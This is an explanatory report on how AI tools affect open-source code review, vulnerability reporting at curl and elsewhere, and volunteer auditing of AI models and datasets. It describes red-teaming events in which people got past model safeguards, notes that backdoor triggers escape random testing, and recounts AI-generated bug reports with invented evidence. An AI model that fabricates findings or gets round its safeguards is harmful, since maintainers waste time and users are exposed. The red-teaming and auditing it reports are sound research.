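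Bots' pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 21% less likely to be accepted at any given moment than all pull requests without a Copilot review, most of which came from people. This is weak evidence that Copilot slowed acceptance, because bots' changes may wait longer with or without its review.

The result is also weak evidence about AI-written code. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a new version of a dependency came out. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all pull requests. Changes that people wrote with AI and submitted from their own accounts were counted as human.

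### A company that doubled its output

Paid teams have coped better with a much larger increase, at least by simple measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

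The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which the researchers took as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a security flaw such as Heartbleed can go unnoticed for years. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old mistakes or new ones.

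The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up partly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of the company's pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

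Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, roughly nine times as many as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The amount of careful review therefore did not increase much, even among paid reviewers with good tools.

He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it placed no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. After developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Many critical open-source projects are old, so their maintainers may gain less from AI when writing code themselves, while still receiving more code from others.

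The company also knew who had written each change and could expect that person to answer questions and fix mistakes, whereas a volunteer often reviews code from a stranger who may never reply. The company could pay for its tools too, and by April 2026 it was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted code, far more than most open-source projects that ask for donations receive.

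## What happens when AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can judge them?

AI tools can also search code that a project accepted years ago. Someone who runs one on a widely used program can send its maintainers a detailed vulnerability report, which they then have to check. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is paid to work on it full time, and support customers also pay for some of his colleagues' time. An unpaid maintainer working alone would have far fewer hours to check the same reports.

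### How curl's reports changed

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% were AI slop, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. In a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg showed a slop report that described a crash in a nonexistent function and gave invented debugger output as evidence.

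Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each report, each spending half an hour to three hours on it. A single false report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time.

Since April 2019, curl had offered money for reports of flaws through a bug bounty on the website HackerOne. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026. The project also moved its reports to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

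The false reports then almost stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and nearly all showed signs of AI use. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024, and a larger share of reports than before described ordinary bugs.

Better AI tools probably explain why more good reports came in. Closing the bounty doesn't explain the increase, though it may have driven away people who wanted easy money. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from 27 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. Overloaded maintainers had more reason to answer, so the replies can't show how common the problem is.

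In late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day on average, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024. If each report took as long as in 2025, seven a week would take the team between 10.5 and 84 hours. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on the reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

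### The July pause and the return of the queue

Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. He wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They took time off, improved the documentation and reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, which suggests that security reports had left them too little time for ordinary code review.

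The pause carried some risk. Curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for doing so require a response within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. No such vulnerability came up. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage during the month, but said it was too early to know.

The break did not stop the heavy flow of reports for long. Few came in during late August, but by early September the team again had a long queue, mostly from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

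The team then gave up secrecy for most reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and to report only high and critical ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions as below high severity. Anyone can now help assess the public reports or write fixes.

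Attackers can also read public bug reports. That matters less if they could find the same flaws with the same tools, as some people who send curl detailed duplicate reports seem to have done. By 21 November, volunteers, many of them newcomers, were sending in fixes for publicly reported bugs. Stenberg welcomed this in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, but he was also spending more time reviewing their pull requests.

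### What Anthropic's scans found in curl

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. It also offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, whose Alpha-Omega program contacted Stenberg. He signed a contract and waited for weeks, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him.

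The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with few false alarms. Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he considered AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than older code scanners. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone. One scan of such a heavily tested project is weak evidence about what Glasswing did for other projects.

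The May report found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, but Anthropic later reported a memory error that was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. An attacker could use it to run code on someone else's machine, though only after what Stenberg called a long series of bad luck.

Because of that discovery, curl joined Anthropic's new OSS Scanner. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, describes it as a free service that uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. On 5 November curl received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

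| Verdict | Findings | Share | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% | Assess it, fix it, trace when it began and publish a security notice |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% | Assess it and fix it |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% | Assess it and close the report |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% | Assess it and reject the proposed change |

It is true that the team confirmed only 11% of the claimed vulnerabilities:

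5 ÷ 45 = 11.1%

It is also true that 91% of the findings identified a real problem:

(5 + 36) ÷ 45 = 91.1%

The first figure measures how well the scanner judged danger, and the second how well it found defects. A team that cared only about vulnerabilities would have had to assess nine reports for each vulnerability it found. If it wanted to repair every defect, about 90% of the reports would have contained one, and it would have had 41 fixes to make. Curl's team took on both jobs. On 18 November it still had 11 of the bugs to fix, and it had not yet looked at another 23 that Anthropic had sent as ordinary bugs.

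The 11% also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity ones, so a few months earlier it might have confirmed some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities.

The completely wrong finding was about curl code that was already correct, and the proposed change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A maintainer who trusted the scanner's record and accepted its patches without reading them would have made curl less safe.

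Anthropic sent 25 more findings in the first week of December, all rated low. The team put them off until after its next release, according to *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

### Why accurate reports take longer to judge

Suppose the maintainer of the small image package gets a report about a function called `read_width`. If the package has no such function, the maintainer can close the report in five minutes. If the function exists and does write past the end of its memory when an image is too wide, the maintainer has to find out whether an outsider can make that happen. Even a real bug may be less dangerous than the report claims. An earlier check might reject such images, the fault might appear only on one old type of processor, or the documentation might tell programmers to check the width themselves.

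In his October talk, Stenberg said that better reports take more time, from hours to days each, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. He considers AI good at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context. The reports are long even when the problem is simple. A Linux kernel contributor who commented on *The pressure* described AI-written reports that list disastrous consequences first, then four or five levels of conditions an attacker must meet. Such reports are hard to dismiss because the reader can't rule out the disaster without checking the conditions.

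In his talk, Stenberg also quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Security engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them at half an hour each, which the firm priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. People who run scans but don't have to check the findings have little reason to limit their scanning.

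### The Linux kernel, Google and a GitHub pilot

Linux kernel developers have added advice on using AI responsibly to their instructions for reporting security bugs. The commenter on Stenberg's post, who helped with that advice, suggested that curl ask for the same things: a short summary, no speculation about consequences, and always a proposed patch. Most kernel developers are paid, but smaller projects face the problem too. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that more projects on GitHub have opened a private channel for vulnerability reports and that researchers are using it at record scale.

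On 1 October, Google stopped accepting most new reports under its reward program for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that automated submissions had overwhelmed even Google's reviewers and that the "vast majority" were worthless. Google still accepts reports of especially dangerous flaws and of attacks through dependencies, and plans an update in early 2027.

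This seems to contradict Stenberg's experience, since curl had little slop by then. When the bad reports arrived, Google was still offering rewards and curl was not, so rewards may attract careless reporters. The two may also count bad reports differently, since Google could be dismissing some that curl would fix as ordinary bugs. In either case, Google had the problem even with paid reviewers.

In a pilot, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, checked AI findings before maintainers saw them. The pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer.

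According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix. The checking took about two days per project. That works out to about one hour of work per finished report if the two days are one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days.

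A maintainer of ImageMagick, a collection of image tools and one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. At one report a day, that is 3.5 to 7 hours a week. A volunteer with five hours a week could spend all of that time reading reports and have none left to write fixes.

By 15 November the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. All six projects had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they may have been better prepared than most.

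### The time between a fix and an attack

Attackers could always work out a flaw from its public fix before users installed the fix, but this used to take skill and time. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less useful and means projects must release fixes faster.

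The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A tool that is better at exploiting known flaws helps attackers most in the days after a fix appears.

Maintainers can shorten only part of this period. Curl moved its October release forward by a few weeks because of the high-severity flaw and published 24 CVEs with the release. Stenberg then adapted the fixes for three older versions, which took 55 patches, as he reports in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Users still have to install fixes once they are released, and some popular websites had not installed the one for Heartbleed almost two months later.

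### What users gain

Every confirmed report leads to a repair, and many of the flaws had been in the code for years. If AI doubled the rate of discovery that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, and maintainers could fix flaws twice as fast too, the average vulnerability would survive for about 750 days instead of 1,501. The share found each year would rise from about 0.22 to

1 − e^(−2 × 365/1,501) ≈ 0.39

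If maintainers can't keep up, the flaws will spend more time in a queue, known to the reporter and perhaps to others.

AI tools also find the kind of flaw that Linus's law covers badly. Stenberg points out that users report problems they have run into, while AI tools report problems that no user has ever had. He considers many of these too theoretical to matter. SecurityWeek knew of no public report of a successful attack on users through a curl flaw, so some of the repairs may have prevented no harm. But Heartbleed was also a problem that ordinary users never ran into.

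It is unclear how long the flood of reports will last. A program has a limited number of flaws, and Stenberg expects the reports to slow down eventually. In one week of November, curl received only eight and confirmed none. But developers keep adding new code, and each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

Fixes that come with reports save some work. A few of the patches from OSS Scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to study the report and write the fix themselves.

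### Machine-checked proofs

Another way to save reviewers' time is to prove that the code is free of a class of flaws. Someone first states a property exactly, for example that a function never reads beyond the end of a message. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the code has this property for every input the statement covers, and a separate program checks each step. If a step is wrong, the check fails, so maintainers don't need to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

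Such proofs used to take more work than volunteers could manage. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One example in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is a proof that test programs built from a library for one family of processors cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their input is below a set size.

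Maintainers still have to read the proven statement carefully, because the proof covers nothing outside it. A proof that OpenSSL never read past the end of a message would have ruled out Heartbleed. But a proof of memory safety would not have stopped the Debian bug or Log4Shell, since neither was a memory error, and a proof about xz's public repository would not have covered its release archive. Developers also have to update a proof when they change the code it covers, although AI has made that much easier.

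### Which steps still need a person

At curl, AI tools now do much of the searching for flaws, draft some of the fixes, and comment on pull requests. People still decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The scanner labeled 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and people who know curl agreed with five. AI may take over more of this judgment, since a model given information about how programs use curl could rule out many harmless bugs.

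The decision is also partly one of policy. When curl's maintainers raised the standard for a low-severity flaw, they were choosing how much time to spend on unlikely dangers and how many notices to send to users. Deciding what a proof should cover, or whether to keep a flaw secret, is also a policy choice. An AI model could advise on any of these, but somebody has to be accountable to users for the choice.

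Curl's maintainers also still approve every contribution by hand, and the backwards patch from November is a good reason to. Once a fix is approved, someone with the right to publish has to release it. In an abandoned project, even an accurate report with a perfect patch would wait, because nobody is there to approve or release it.

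## Can volunteers check open AI models and their training data?

A maintainer who doubts a patch to curl can read the lines it changes, but an AI model has no comparable lines to read. Outsiders can test how the model behaves and, if its developers publish the training data, search that too. They have found serious problems both ways, but many of them were paid researchers, and they could seldom fix what they found.

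### What there is to check

A language model is built from training data, much of it text from the web. Training code repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting that text. The finished model consists of the weights and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an answer. An auditor can examine the data, the training code, the weights or the model's behaviour.

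Programmers can review training code much as they review other software. Weights are harder to review. Anyone can download an open-weight model and see every number in it, but a single number means nothing by itself, and no line in the file lists the requests the model will refuse. The test files that hid the xz backdoor were also public but hard to interpret. Although researchers can trace some of the calculations inside a model, nobody can yet work out everything it will do by studying its weights.

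Auditors therefore rely mostly on tests, which cover only the inputs they try. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 questions about medicines. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen questions will reveal the problem is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.10

To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer, the auditor would need to ask about 30,000 questions, and somebody would have to judge the responses. If an attacker had trained the model to give that answer only after a secret phrase, random questions would almost certainly never reveal it.

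Many open models, such as Qwen 3, are only open-weight. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "fully open" model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the training data for every stage, the code that cleaned the data and trained the model, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Users can trace parts of the model's reasoning back to the training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips.

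It is still expensive to confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. Training and evaluating the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

A volunteer can rebuild a package like xz on a home computer and compare the result with Debian's copy, but almost no volunteer could afford to repeat the training of a large open AI model. An outsider might rerun a short stretch of the training between two saved checkpoints for much less, but that would check only that stretch.

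The data is also too large to read in full. Olmo 3's first training stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a token is three-quarters of a word on average, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to read them all. Auditors have to search the data with software or read small samples.

### What auditors found in image datasets

LAION, a non-profit, publishes huge tables of links to images on the web and their captions. Developers use these tables to train image generators. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) documents pornography, racist slurs and images of rape in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image–caption pairs.

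*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) then compared LAION-400M with the English part of its successor, LAION-5B, which has about two billion pairs. A program scored 16 million captions, 100,000 from each of the two datasets' 160 files, for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 12% even after allowing for sampling error. At a rate of 0.344%, the larger dataset would contain roughly eight million such captions.

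The program sometimes gave high hate scores to captions that many people would not call hateful. For example, it gave 0.90 to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. The comparison is more reliable than the rates, because the same program scored both datasets. But it doesn't prove that size caused the difference, because LAION had also relaxed its rule for how closely a caption must match its image.

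Later researchers could build on this work because the data was public. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) extended the analysis to the whole dataset. It also describes another study by Birhane and colleagues, in which some large models trained on more LAION data were 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. Some smaller models became less likely to do so.

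The most serious finding came from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, who reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, Thiel's team compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to view any. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

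According to LAION (2024), Thiel identified 1,008 links out of 5.8 billion, or about one in 5.8 million. A random sample of a million links would have had about a 16% chance of including any of them. LAION had tried to filter out such material before publishing the dataset, but 404 Media reports that public chats showed its leaders knew some might have got through.

LAION withdrew the dataset the day Thiel's report came out and published a cleaned version in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared its records with Thiel's list and 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But fingerprints can identify only images that somebody has already reported, so the true number could be higher. LAION also removed about 65 million entries as a precaution because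 both its image and text filters had flagged them.

LAION argues that open datasets, like open-source programs, improve when many people examine them, which is Linus's law applied to data. But although LAION-5B had been public since 2022, it took a specialist with access to fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images to establish that the dataset contained links to such images.

Cleaning up one dataset left problems in others. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs that overlaps considerably with LAION-5B. The researchers found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés. CommonPool's creators had provided a tool to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 100 million faces or more. By then, people had downloaded CommonPool and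 related datasets 2.2 million times.

### Missing and wrong licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether developers had permission to use their training data. It traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. These datasets are mostly for the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators gathered licence information from websites and papers, looked for a licence that the original authors had given to the data itself, and sorted the licences by what they allowed.

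More than 70% of the licences on popular hosting sites were "unspecified". The annotators cut this share to about 30%, largely by going back to the original sources. On the hosting site Hugging Face, 66% of the licences they analysed were in the wrong category, often one more permissive than the authors had intended. A developer who trusted those labels could have used data commercially against its authors' wishes. The initiative published its corrections, so other developers don't have to repeat the search.

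Outsiders could not have done any of these audits if the companies had kept the data secret. The companies could have run the same checks, but everyone else would have had to trust the results. Hong and colleagues point to a partial workaround, which is that other researchers have got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data, including personal information. Such pieces can prove that a particular text was in the data, but not how much similar material the data contains.

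### Public tests of how models behave

Outsiders can test a closed model's behaviour if its owner gives them access. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, AI companies provided their models for what Mislove (2023), then a White House official, called the first public test of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 hackers tried to provoke bad answers from eight closed models in more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' report, quoted by OODA Loop.

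The 2024 event focused on one open model, OLMo, an earlier version of Olmo 3. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers submitted 200 reports in two days. Judges compared each report with the model's documentation, which stated what OLMo was supposed to do and was deliberately written to overpromise.

Many hackers submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. In ordinary software, one input that reliably breaks a security rule is enough to prove a vulnerability. But developers expect a language model to fail sometimes, so one bad answer may be part of a failure rate they already know about. The judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, such as a type of request that repeatedly got past the safeguards, and paid $500 for it, compared with $50 for an interesting single prompt. When people began mass-producing single prompts that tricked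 the safeguards, the judges stopped paying for them. This frustrated one security engineer at first, but he or she learned to collect better evidence and eventually earned $2,350.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small scientific peer review. Some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry, and the judges had experts at hand. A volunteer maintainer who received 200 such reports would probably not have that help.

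Open weights let people run tests at home without the developer's permission. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this model could run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needed 80. More than 5,900 people took part, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team finished in the top 20.

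A larger contest that spring tested 22 unnamed models acting as agents. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 1.8 million attempts to make the models misbehave, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. This rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour, because the participants were trying to cause it.

In 2026, paid specialists ran several of the most important tests of open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its results on safeguards and security mixed (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). UK AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, partly by having them attack simulated networks. Researchers at a Canadian university and the non-profit FAR.AI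 tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo (*Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’*, 2026).

### Cost, legal risk and nowhere to report

Even Birhane and colleagues, who examined LAION's captions, lacked the resources to check everything. They note that downloading the English part of LAION-5B takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and that running programs on it requires additional computing power. They could not estimate how many of the images were screenshots. They argue that creating such a dataset takes less work than checking it properly.

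An auditor can also break the law by accident. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B's images would have child sexual abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid them. Most American institutions are not allowed to view such images even to confirm what they are, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Checking files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images reduces the legal risk and the distress of looking, but child-protection organisations control the lists of fingerprints, and a volunteer working alone may have trouble getting them.

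People who find a flaw may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Some systems accepted only reports of security vulnerabilities, and others accepted only reports of harm that had already happened. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and few explained what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

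Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software vulnerability reporting. A trick that works on one company's model may work on others, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The person who finds the flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company. The researchers' system, FLARE-AI, lets someone send one report to several developers and public bodies. They had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

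Longpre et al. and McGregor et al. also call for a safe harbour, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Software security researchers took decades to build a working relationship with companies, and AI auditors have not had that time. LAION, for example, complained that it had learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication. Under the usual practice for software vulnerabilities, it would have heard first and had time to act.

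### Whether developers can repair a flaw

The quickest repair after the OLMo event was to change the documentation. It had implied that the model could handle requests for legal advice, but one participant showed that some of the advice the model readily gave was wrong or invented. The judges changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. This may stop a careful user from relying on OLMo in court, but the model would still give the same answers.

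Some flaws are in the ordinary software around a model, and developers can fix those in the usual way. OLMo had a separate filter for harmful requests. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that when the filter caught a harmful request, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. A programmer could change a little code to replace that step with a fixed refusal.

Correcting a flaw in the weights usually takes more training. For Olmo 3, the later stages that shape how the model answers took about nine of the 56 days, and repeating them would cost about $440,000 at the same price per processor-hour. A small correction might cost far less. But more training can change other behaviour, so the developers have to test the model again. Mahari and colleagues call training on data "largely irreversible", and if the flaw comes from the original data, the developers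 may have to repeat the whole process to be sure that data no longer has any influence.

Developers also can't recall copies. LAION offered people who had kept the old dataset a way to clean it safely by deleting everything missing from the new version. LAION had also removed millions of harmless links, so comparing the versions didn't reveal which links were illegal. But cleaning the dataset didn't change models that had already learned from it. Fortune (2023) reported Thiel's suggestion that websites stop offering an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company Runway ML removed one from Hugging Face only in August 2024, eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

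Old copies of software also stay in use, as Heartbleed showed, but most of their owners would want the fix if they knew about it. Someone who uses a model to make abusive images has a reason to keep the old version. Closed models are harder for outsiders to inspect, but they are easier to correct because the owner can replace the model for all users at once.

### How many of these auditors are volunteers

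| Work | Who did it | Employers and known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues on LAION captions | Five researchers, two of them independent | Two universities, the Mozilla Foundation and Hugging Face, which had helped sponsor LAION-5B; one researcher had a US government science grant |
| Thiel on LAION-5B | Stanford Internet Observatory | Stanford University employed Thiel |
| Hong and colleagues on CommonPool | University researchers | Three universities; one researcher also worked for Amazon |
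| Mahari and colleagues on licences | Researchers from universities and companies, with some volunteers | MIT and other employers; the project later won a Mozilla award |
| McGregor and colleagues on OLMo | 495 hackers, with staff as judges | The Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes employed the judges; hackers shared $7,400 |

The Data Provenance Initiative comes closest to a volunteer open-source project. The Mozilla Foundation calls it a volunteer research collective with more than 50 contributors in 15 countries. But MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI receives 2024 Infrastructure Fund award* describes it as a research project of two MIT groups and reports that award winners receive up to $50,000. Many contributors are academics who, unlike most unpaid maintainers with jobs in other fields, may be able to count the work as part of their jobs.

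The hackers at the OLMo event were closer to ordinary volunteers, because at least 393 of the 495 participants, or about four in five, won no prize money. One person won $2,350 of the $7,400 and the smallest prize was $50, so at most 101 others could have won anything. However, some participants may have been at the conference for their employers, and all of them had two days of direct help from staff and volunteers who explained what a good report needed.
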